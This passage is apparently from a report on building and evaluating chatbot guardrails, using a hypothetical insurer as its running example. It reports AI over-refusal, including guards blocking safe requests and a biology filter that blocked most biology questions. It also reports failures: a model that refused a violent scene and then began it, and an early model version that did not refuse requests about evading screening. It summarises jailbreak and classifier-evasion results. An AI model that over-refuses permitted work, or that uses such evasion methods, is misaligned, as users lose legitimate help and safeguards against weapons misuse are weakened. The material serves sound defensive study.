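A single threshold on the overall score treats every category alike, which rarely makes sense. The hypothetical insurer might set its threshold at 0.2 for self-harm and 0.7 for violence, so that a message scoring 0.4 on both would count only as possible self-harm. The lower threshold for self-harm produces more false alarms, but the insurer can tolerate them if its response to them is gentle.

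Llama Guard has separate instructions for checking requests and answers. In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks an acceptable question about how to buy a tiger, but the chatbot gives an unacceptable answer by recommending stealing one from a zoo.

### Fixed categories or a written policy

A traditional classifier learns to detect harmful output from labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that these examples don't include the policy behind the labels, so the classifier has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. A company that changes its policy has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

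In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one guard design on several datasets. Their results suggest that a guard closely follows the labels it was trained on. On requests from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, the version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 0.84, while the version trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix, had 0.69. On WildGuardMix, the ToxicChat version had 0.74 and the WildGuardMix version had 0.89.

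The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a written policy from the operator along with the content to be checked, and reason in writing about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The insurer's lawyers could reword a rule and test it on old conversations the same day. The difference from Llama Guard is one of degree. Llama Guard also takes its categories from the prompt, and Inan and colleagues had some success in giving it new ones, but they had trained it on a single set of guidelines.

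This flexibility has drawbacks. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to classify each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3 percent of items, compared with 32.5 percent for the general-purpose model it came from. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. The reasoning can help a reviewer, but it can also contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy, so the reviewer should check it against the policy itself.

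The two kinds of guard can work together. For self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier with high recall to pick out content that might be relevant, then has a slower reasoning model review only that content. Even so, this kind of reasoning took up to 16 percent of all computation in some of the company's launches.

Neither kind of guard covers a harm that nobody has described. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, guards with fixed categories can miss subtle harms, implicit bias and harmful output in languages other than English. A new policy can close such a gap quickly, but only after somebody notices it.

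### Where in the conversation to check

Suppose the insurer's chatbot takes 6 seconds to write an answer of ten sentences of equal length, and each check takes 0.3 seconds.

| What the guard checks | What it sees | Delay | What the member has read when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The conversation so far | The answer starts 0.3 seconds later | Nothing |
| The finished answer | The conversation and the whole answer | Nothing appears for 6.3 seconds | Nothing |
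| Each sentence before display | The conversation and the answer so far | The first sentence appears after 0.9 seconds | Any earlier sentences |
| The answer after display | The conversation and the whole answer | None | Possibly all of it |

Checking the request is quick and avoids spending computation on an answer that nobody should receive. In the case of the forged doctor's note, the evidence was also in the request. But the guard has to act before the model has written anything. If a member asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, the model may well respond with a sensible warning, which the member won't see if the guard blocks the question.

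In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue that this is the main cause of over-refusal. They built a guard called OutGuard for models that read images as well as text. OutGuard reads the model's activations for the words of its answer. Its training labels depend on whether the answer was harmful, so a dangerous request counts as safe if the model refuses it or responds with a warning. On their test set with the model LLaVA, OutGuard wrongly blocked 7 percent of safe cases and missed 5.5 percent of harmful ones.

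An older guard, LoD, originally blocked 63 percent of the safe cases. When Li and Zhan retrained it with labels based on the answers, that figure fell to 11 percent, but its miss rate rose from 0.3 to 9.5 percent. Most of OutGuard's reduction in over-refusal therefore came from judging answers rather than from the rest of its design.

These figures probably overstate the benefit to users. The scoring appears to count an over-refusal when a guard blocks a dangerous request that the model would have refused anyway, even though the user gets a refusal either way. This problem does not arise with the alarming-sounding but harmless prompts that Li and Zhan also used. OutGuard still refused 58 percent of these with LLaVA and 63 percent with a Qwen model, while the other guards refused between 71 and 100 percent.

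OutGuard took about 0.2 seconds per decision on average. The insurer cannot read the activations of a model it rents, but it can apply the same principle by giving the finished text to a separate guard.

Showing each sentence as it passes the filter makes the chatbot feel faster, but a harmful meaning may emerge only at the end. By the time the software withdraws the text, the user has already read the earlier sentences. Checking text only after displaying it is weaker still, though it can stop the conversation or alert staff. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model after display to keep replies fast.

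A faster guard makes the choice easier. Islam and colleagues built one that compares the best harmless reading of a request with the best harmful one. An earlier version wrote out this reasoning before each verdict. The new version reasons in its internal states instead, and was 19.4 times faster when it handled one request at a time. It can write an explanation afterwards if asked, but the explanation doesn't affect the decision.

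Wherever the filter runs, it should check more than the latest message. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* describes signs of self-harm risk that build up over several turns, though each turn might seem unremarkable alone.

### A self-harm rule for the insurer

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions, criteria for both sides of the line and a few short examples close to it. It advises against words such as "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests favoured policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. A shortened version for the hypothetical insurer could read:

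> Read the member's latest message together with the earlier conversation, and return URGENT, UNCLEAR or NONE. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, and includes suicide. Return URGENT if the member expresses a wish to die or an intention to self-harm, reports having just self-harmed, or reports that another person is in immediate danger of self-harm. Return UNCLEAR if the member expresses despair that could be about their life or only about an illness, a bill or a claim. Return NONE if the member uses an alarming word as a figure of speech, or asks about cover for mental health care with no sign of present danger. If two labels fit, return the more serious one.

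A clear case is the message "I don't want to live any more. Which form do I send in?" Its label is URGENT, even though the only question is about a form. A chatbot that answered only the question would send the link to the claims form, which is how the insurer's chatbot failed.

A member who writes "I can't keep going like this. Every month there's another bill" may be worn out by paperwork or may be thinking of suicide. Because the message could mean either, the guard should label it UNCLEAR, and the chatbot should ask which the member means. If the rule allowed only yes or no, the guard would have to guess.

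The message "This paperwork is killing me. Can I upload it instead?" gets the label NONE. A list of banned words would hold up this question about uploading a file because it contains "killing."

The insurer needs a second rule for the reply. Under Llama Guard's guideline, a reply to somebody who expresses an intent to harm themselves is unsafe if it doesn't link to suitable health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. The link to the claims form would fail that test. But a link to a crisis line would pass on its own, so the insurer should also specify what the rest of the reply contains.

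### Why blocking can be the wrong action

Blocking output works when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for self-harm. Deleting a message does nothing for a user who says they want to die, because the danger is in their situation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* warns that a reply that misses urgency or emotional context can seem dismissive and make a person's anxiety worse.

A supportive reply acknowledges the disclosure, asks about immediate danger and gives the person a way to reach help now. In the United States, the insurer's reply could read: "I'm sorry you're going through this. Are you safe right now? You can call or text 988 at any time to reach a crisis counsellor. If you are in immediate danger, call 911." Clinicians should approve the wording in advance, and the software should insert it unchanged, because a model writing its own reply could invent a phone number.

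The software can go further and pass the conversation to a trained employee, so that the member does not have to explain everything again. If nobody is on duty, the chatbot must not promise a call. The insurer can use one score with two thresholds, a low one for showing the crisis line and a higher one for alerting staff, because an unneeded phone number does much less harm than an unneeded intervention.

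### The tests of ChatGPT for Teens

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to apply protective settings automatically when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The settings were to include safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, along with a Study Mode that guides pupils through homework. Parents who linked their account to their child's would receive notifications in "limited high-risk situations", and ChatGPT would not use romantic language or imply that it had feelings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to keep teenagers safe even if their parents used no controls.

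When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky wrote *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of technology. They supported a separate teenage mode in principle but asked how often alerts would fail to reach parents.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute had tested ChatGPT that summer and repeated the same prompts after the product's launch, for a total of more than 4,000. Its main test of crisis replies used 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

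| Content of ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26 percent of the cases by the institute's measure. The measure did not count telling a trusted adult as a resource, so some of those replies may still have given useful advice. Nearly all replies before the launch included questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13 percent of later replies did. On matched prompts, the reading level of the replies also rose from about eighth grade to tenth grade.

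The institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, and it did not measure how well its raters agreed. The tests are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT often omitted help that psychiatrists considered necessary, but weaker evidence that the teenage mode caused the decline.

The failures varied by condition. The share of replies that listed a hotline fell from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, and from 63 to 3 percent for depression, but rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use. An earlier test by Common Sense Media found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Their makers had worked on suicide prevention, but the chatbots still failed on conditions such as anxiety, depression and psychosis.

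ChatGPT was better at withholding dangerous content. It generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and it refused all sexual role-play. It was less consistent about violence. In one case it declined to act out a violent scene and then began the scene in its next sentence, so a guard that checked only the opening would have classified the response as a refusal.

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and testers played four fictional teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert. In the wider tests, which ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch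 came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

OpenAI disputed this. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this requirement to a help page. The institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for longer and some for less, and stood by its interpretation.

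The delay could explain part of the result, but not the missing alerts on accounts linked for longer. It is also another possible reason why older accounts, which had been linked for weeks, produced alerts. Under either explanation, parents cannot rely on alerts on the first day. Linking an account, waiting a day and then making a single explicit disclosure would help to separate the two explanations.

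The two sides also disagreed about age. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and entered about 1,000 prompts over seven days. Some prompts gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched on the teenage mode. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says its system weighs several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protection in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the system never works, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections.

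OpenAI also told Fried that its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period, but that increase does not measure how many of the teenagers who needed a hotline saw one. Pupils could easily leave Study Mode during hours that a parent had set, which the institute called a failure and OpenAI said was intentional. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, a conflict of interest that would more naturally produce a lenient verdict than a harsh one.

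### When the filter does the harm

Unneeded crisis messages can also do harm. The psychiatrists judged that none of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. The institute warns that teenagers who constantly see such messages may have stopped reading them by the time they need one. Young people with ADHD would face this risk more than others.

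Alerts can also put someone in danger. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting her father could have been worse. A system that sends alerts needs a way to choose a safe recipient.

Filters for hateful language can block messages from the people they are meant to protect. Llama Guard's guideline on hate covers statements that "contain slurs", whatever the speaker's purpose. If the guard followed this guideline literally, it would block a complaint in which a member of the insurer's plan quotes a racial slur that a clinic receptionist used against them. It could also block someone who uses a reclaimed slur about themselves.

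Training data can have the same effect without any such rule. If the word "gay" appears mostly in hateful examples, a classifier may treat the word itself as a warning sign and give a high score to a man's question about cover for his husband. This is not inevitable. The institute found that ChatGPT's advice to teenagers about coming out was generally suitable for their age.

An average error rate can hide the problem. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 harmless messages to the insurer mention being gay or transgender, and that the guard wrongly blocks 20 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest. It makes 138 mistakes, an overall false positive rate of only 1.4 percent, but the messages that mention being gay or transgender are 20 times as likely to be wrongly blocked as the others. The insurer would see this only if it counted errors separately for each group.

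At its medium reasoning setting, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85 percent on an exam translated into Spanish and 58 percent on the Yoruba version. OpenAI cautions that the exam does not directly measure how well the model classifies content, but the gap is wide enough to justify testing a guard in every language that members use.

A written policy makes some of these errors easier to correct. The insurer can state that quoting abuse to report it is allowed, and add examples of harmless messages that mention a minority group. It can also send doubtful cases to reviewers who know the dialect or community concerned. Making the same correction to a guard trained on a fixed list requires new labels from people who can tell an insult from a complaint about one.

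## Preventing deliberate misuse

### Why misuse is harder to stop than accidents

A person who sets out to misuse a chatbot can search for the requests that its guardrails miss. The insurer's members don't choose their questions to defeat the grounding check, so its hypothetical miss rate of 10 percent should stay fairly steady from month to month. A forger whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

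1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt were independent, a forger who tried ten times would have about a 50 percent chance of getting past a guardrail that stops 93 percent of attempts. The chance would be higher if the forger learned from each refusal and lower if they kept repeating a hopeless request.

Developers report results in the same range for their own models. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) charted success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text designed to get around its safeguards. The rates fell somewhat across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

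*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later test in which Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted fully, and success rates reached 88 percent. Cisco sells security products, and 88 percent is the highest rate from a different kind of test, so the figure doesn't show that the earlier decline has reversed.

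People with legitimate purposes also ask many dangerous questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could send identical requests, and a poisoner who knows this will try to sound like a researcher.

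Sometimes a user's intent shows only across many requests. A member might ask the insurer's chatbot what a doctor's note must contain, when cover starts and how long a claim takes. These are ordinary questions, but if the same account asks them about five different injuries in a month, the pattern may indicate fraud.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to resist attacks that the developers invent for training. The trained model's response depends on the current conversation. This defence needs no extra computation while the chatbot runs, but it tends to block harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a medicine is lethal.

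Training alone can leave large gaps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model trained to refuse, on automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons. They used only attacks that had worked on a model without such training, and 86 percent of these also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the training stopped about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, and later models may do better.

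Refusals can also weaken from one model to the next. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, unlike earlier models in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all the product's safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness.

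### Altered medical notes

*The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (Yadav and Yadav, 2026) tested requests similar to the insurer's example of a forged doctor's note. The researchers asked three commercial systems to replace names, dates or diagnoses in ten public templates of notes that excuse a patient from work or school. They presented each template in three document formats and used four wordings, for a total of 2,100 undisguised requests per system and 6,300 overall.

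Gemini 2.5 refused none of the requests, GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66 percent. Claude's refusal rate ranged from 7 to 100 percent depending on the format, but the wording made little difference. Yadav and Yadav conclude that the safeguards respond more to the form of a document than to the purpose of the request.

Claude turned down every request to alter an image, but Claude models write text and don't generate images directly, so the study may have counted "I can't edit this image" as a refusal. The templates also contained placeholder names such as John Doe, and a clinic receptionist filling in a form would make much the same request. The study didn't include plainly legitimate edits for comparison, so it can't show how many of those a stricter guardrail would block.

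Yadav and Yadav also tested whether people could spot the alterations. They showed 116 participants a mix of unaltered notes and altered ones, choosing only alterations with no visible mistakes. Participants flagged 36 percent of the altered notes as suspicious, but the study's figures imply that they also flagged about 44 percent of the unaltered notes, so their suspicion did not help them find the altered ones.

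The insurer can avoid guessing at intent by adopting a rule that forbids its chatbot from editing medical documents, whoever asks and whatever the format. The chatbot's job doesn't require such edits, and the rule would inconvenience few honest members, since a member whose note contains a mistake needs the clinic to correct it. The insurer should test the rule separately in every format the chatbot accepts, because a good result in one format may not carry over to the others.

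The forger can still use another company's chatbot, so the insurer has to check the notes it receives as well as the ones its own chatbot handles. Reading them closely is not enough. For costly claims, staff could confirm the date of injury with the clinic.

### Constitutional Classifiers

For a few grave dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, some developers add specialized guard models. Real examples of harmful requests in these fields are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues generated their training data in four steps from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is harmful and what is harmless.

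1. People write the rules. For chemical weapons, the harmful side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless side includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A model that has had no training to refuse writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software makes the examples more varied by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding the features of known attacks. A model also invents new attacks.
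4. The researchers train the classifiers on these examples together with a large pool of harmless text.

When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real incidents. The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones, because the classifier learns from them what not to flag.

The 2025 design used two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or word fragment), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

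Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, although nine answered more than six. One report initially appeared to succeed because a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

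A later version was cheap enough to use. It reduced the success rate of the generated attacks about chemical weapons from 86 percent to under 5 percent, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. This version was tested only against automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on an earlier version, so the 0.38-point increase doesn't apply to the system that people tested.

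Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection still helps when a dangerous process has many steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker who needs detailed answers for all ten steps, and has a 60 percent chance of getting each one, has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of getting them all, or about 0.6 percent. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of information, but a trained chemist could probably fill in some missing steps without the model.

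### Probes and a cheaper successor

Anthropic's further testing found attacks that evaded the 2025 design, which judged requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but required about 50 percent more computation, so they looked for a less computationally intensive way to decide which exchanges needed it.

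They used a probe, which reads the model's activations, as some hallucination detectors do. By the paper's estimates for Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. Many harmful answers start harmlessly, so training directly on these labels would teach the probe to treat harmless openings as suspicious. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not affect the result too much.

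In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the software combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An innocent exchange that the probe flags therefore gets a second check before any refusal. The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

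| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

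If the 2025 design added about 24 percent to the computation needed to run a model, the final system would add less than 1 percent. The refusal rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent, measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper. But when they rebuilt the 2025 design, the rate was only 0.073 percent.

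The evidence for stronger resistance rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three to four on average, but would have turned up one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The tests also used different guarded models and, in some cases, different questions and rewards. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked across the field against the design with two classifiers in sequence, though the attacks took substantial effort and automated tools.

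The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so scientists are the users it is most likely to block by mistake. The insurer rents its model, so only the developer could run a probe on it.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for several fields. When a classifier fires, the system passes the request to an older, less capable model, so the user still gets a response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average and that the safeguards will sometimes catch harmless requests.

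That average understates the effect on users who asked about biology, because the launch version blocked almost all of their questions on the subject. Anthropic says it chose this deliberately because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

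In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so professional biologists still cannot use the model for much of their work. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but does not say what share get past it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change weakened protection.

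Repeated outside tests can detect changes like this. SecureBio regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). Most scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent.

A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic had its bioweapon classifiers switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it guarded its public chatbot but gave temporary claims staff an unguarded version.

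### Limits and bans on accounts

With account controls, a company monitors what a customer does over days or weeks, so it can detect patterns that no single message reveals. When a pattern looks suspicious, the company can slow, suspend or close the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring alongside safeguards that block misuse.

These controls also limit how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 7 percent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 52 percent of the time. Suspending the account after three blocked requests would lower that to about 20 percent. But the attacker can open another account, so the limit works well only when accounts are hard to get. The insurer can make them harder to get by requiring a membership number, which a forger cannot easily replace.

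The insurer has to store conversations and pay people to investigate them, which is a serious intrusion on privacy when the conversations concern health. Researchers who test safeguards may lose their accounts because their work looks like an attack. An ordinary customer may also lose their account for rewording a harmless question that the filter keeps blocking, because attackers reword blocked questions too. The insurer should therefore have a person review any suspension, and should suspend only functions such as uploading documents, so that a sick customer can still ask about cover.

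CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a September 2026 case in which Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording does not rule out that the scientists' work was innocent.

### Verified access for professionals

When a company cannot tell from a request whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a poisoner, it can ask for evidence about the person. Under verified access, the company checks who applicants are, where they work and why they need the model, then relaxes some safeguards for those it approves. SecureBio sorts its prompts into three groups that fit this approach. It would restrict the most dangerous topics, open less dangerous but still risky ones to verified researchers, and leave harmless biology open to everyone.

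Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5, which is for the public, and Mythos 5, which lifts some safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic limits that newer model to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-sciences model.

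Vetting takes staff time and makes applicants wait. It is likely to exclude capable people who lack a recognised employer, such as independent researchers, students and scientists at small institutions abroad. It can also admit the wrong people, because a genuine qualification does not prove good intent. The users in the CBS News report were scientists. Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring, arguably more than others, because the model restricts them less.

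The insurer could use the same idea for corrections to medical notes. A clinic with a verified account could submit a corrected date directly, while a member could only ask the clinic to submit one. The insurer could then accept honest corrections without judging how a request is worded.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences depend on the developer running the model. But some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use a classifier or a probe, and the developer has no account to suspend. The developer also cannot recall copies already downloaded.

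The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, so they remain when the model is shared, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning, but Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can reverse it. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

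Researchers can study open-weight models closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. But these models also limit how long the safeguards on a closed model can keep a capability out of reach. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model can do a dangerous task well enough, an attacker no longer needs to defeat the closed model's classifiers. Open-weight models can probably already forge medical notes well enough, since that takes no advanced scientific ability.

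Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a more durable safeguard, because further training can undo it only by teaching the model knowledge it never had. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this works better for complex tasks, such as help with developing weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers struggle to find every harmful document because the datasets are so large. Removing whole topics also takes useful knowledge away from everyone who downloads the model, including vaccine researchers, and a verification programme cannot restore it.

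## Making outputs traceable

All of these checks let some bad answers through, and whoever deals with one afterwards needs to know where it came from. That can mean finding out which source supports the answer, which system and steps produced it, or whether an AI made it at all. The hypothetical insurer needed the source and the steps when a member complained about the physiotherapy bill. It may also need to know whether an AI made or altered a doctor's note that arrives by email.

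The insurer can keep records of what its own chatbot did, but those records don't help it trace a note from somewhere else. Unless the note carries a mark of its origin, the insurer has to guess where it came from. Neither records nor marks make an answer true or safe. The promise of 30 physiotherapy visits would have been just as wrong if the insurer had a complete record of it, and a watermark appears on a chatbot's invented answers as well as its correct ones.

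### What a usable record contains

A source record links an answer to the passages the chatbot was working from, and an audit record lists the software versions and steps involved. The system has to write both as it works, because the chatbot can't supply them later. If staff ask it why it promised 30 visits, it will generate a plausible explanation the same way it generated the promise. The model also writes the citations in its original answer, so the search software's list of what it fetched is better evidence. That list shows only which passages the model was given, and the grounding check has to assess whether they support the claim.

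A record of the physiotherapy answer might look like this. All the entries are hypothetical.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "How many physio visits do I get, and do I need a referral?", with the time, the earlier messages and the member's plan (2026 edition) |
| Retrieved passages | Plan document, 2025 edition, clause 7.2: 30 visits a year, no referral |
| Model version | The developer's exact version identifier, the settings and version 14 of the insurer's instructions |
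| Policy version | Version 3 of the rule on statements about cover, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Answer | The exact text that the member saw |
| Guardrail decisions | Grounding check: score 0.04, passed |
| Human overrides | None |

With this record, staff can find the fault in a few minutes. The member has the 2026 plan, which allows 12 visits and requires a referral, but the search fetched the 2025 edition. The model reported that passage accurately, and the grounding check approved the answer because the check used the same outdated passage. The insurer needs to remove the old edition from the search or filter the search by plan year. It can also look up every other answer that relied on clause 7.2 of the 2025 edition and write to those members before they book treatment.

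Without the record, staff have only the member's account and perhaps a screenshot. They might ask the chatbot the same question and get the right answer, because the search returned a different passage or a colleague had since updated the documents. They could easily conclude that the model had hallucinated and pay for a better model, which would still quote the old edition. Lowering the guardrail's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would not help, because an answer that scores 0.04 would still pass.

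The same wrong sentence could have had other causes, each requiring a different repair. If the record showed the correct passage and a score of 0.42, the model misread the document and the guardrail narrowly missed the error. If it showed a score of 0.8 and an override, an employee released an answer that the guardrail had stopped.

Version numbers need care, because a rented model can change while its name stays the same. For documents, the insurer can keep one copy of each edition and put only a hash in the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single character changes the code. Hashes can also protect the records. If each record includes the hash of the one before it, and somebody outside the team regularly receives the latest hash, nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. This matters in a dispute, because the member would otherwise have to trust a file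 that the insurer's staff can edit.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping logs

The physiotherapy record reveals that a member wants treatment, and other conversations contain diagnoses or thoughts of suicide. A store of these records would be valuable to a thief, and the insurer would be tempted to use it for other purposes, such as setting prices. Members who suspected this might stop asking questions. But a bill can arrive months after the conversation, so an insurer that deletes everything after 30 days would often have no record when a member complains.

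One reasonable compromise is to keep the full record until the member can no longer dispute the claim, then delete the conversation and the member's identity but keep the versions, scores and document hashes. Until then, the insurer can store names separately from conversations, limit who can link the two, and log each time someone does. Access should be more restricted for conversations about self-harm than for questions about physiotherapy.

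Logging rules written for one purpose may not suit another. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to the marking rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It lets developers log their systems' output so that they can recognise it later, but the logs may contain only that output. Users must be able to control what the developer logs and for how long, and the code does not generally commit developers to keeping prompts. If its logs were restricted in this way, the insurer could confirm that its chatbot had promised 30 visits but could not find out why. Keeping a fuller record therefore needs a separate justification and retention period.

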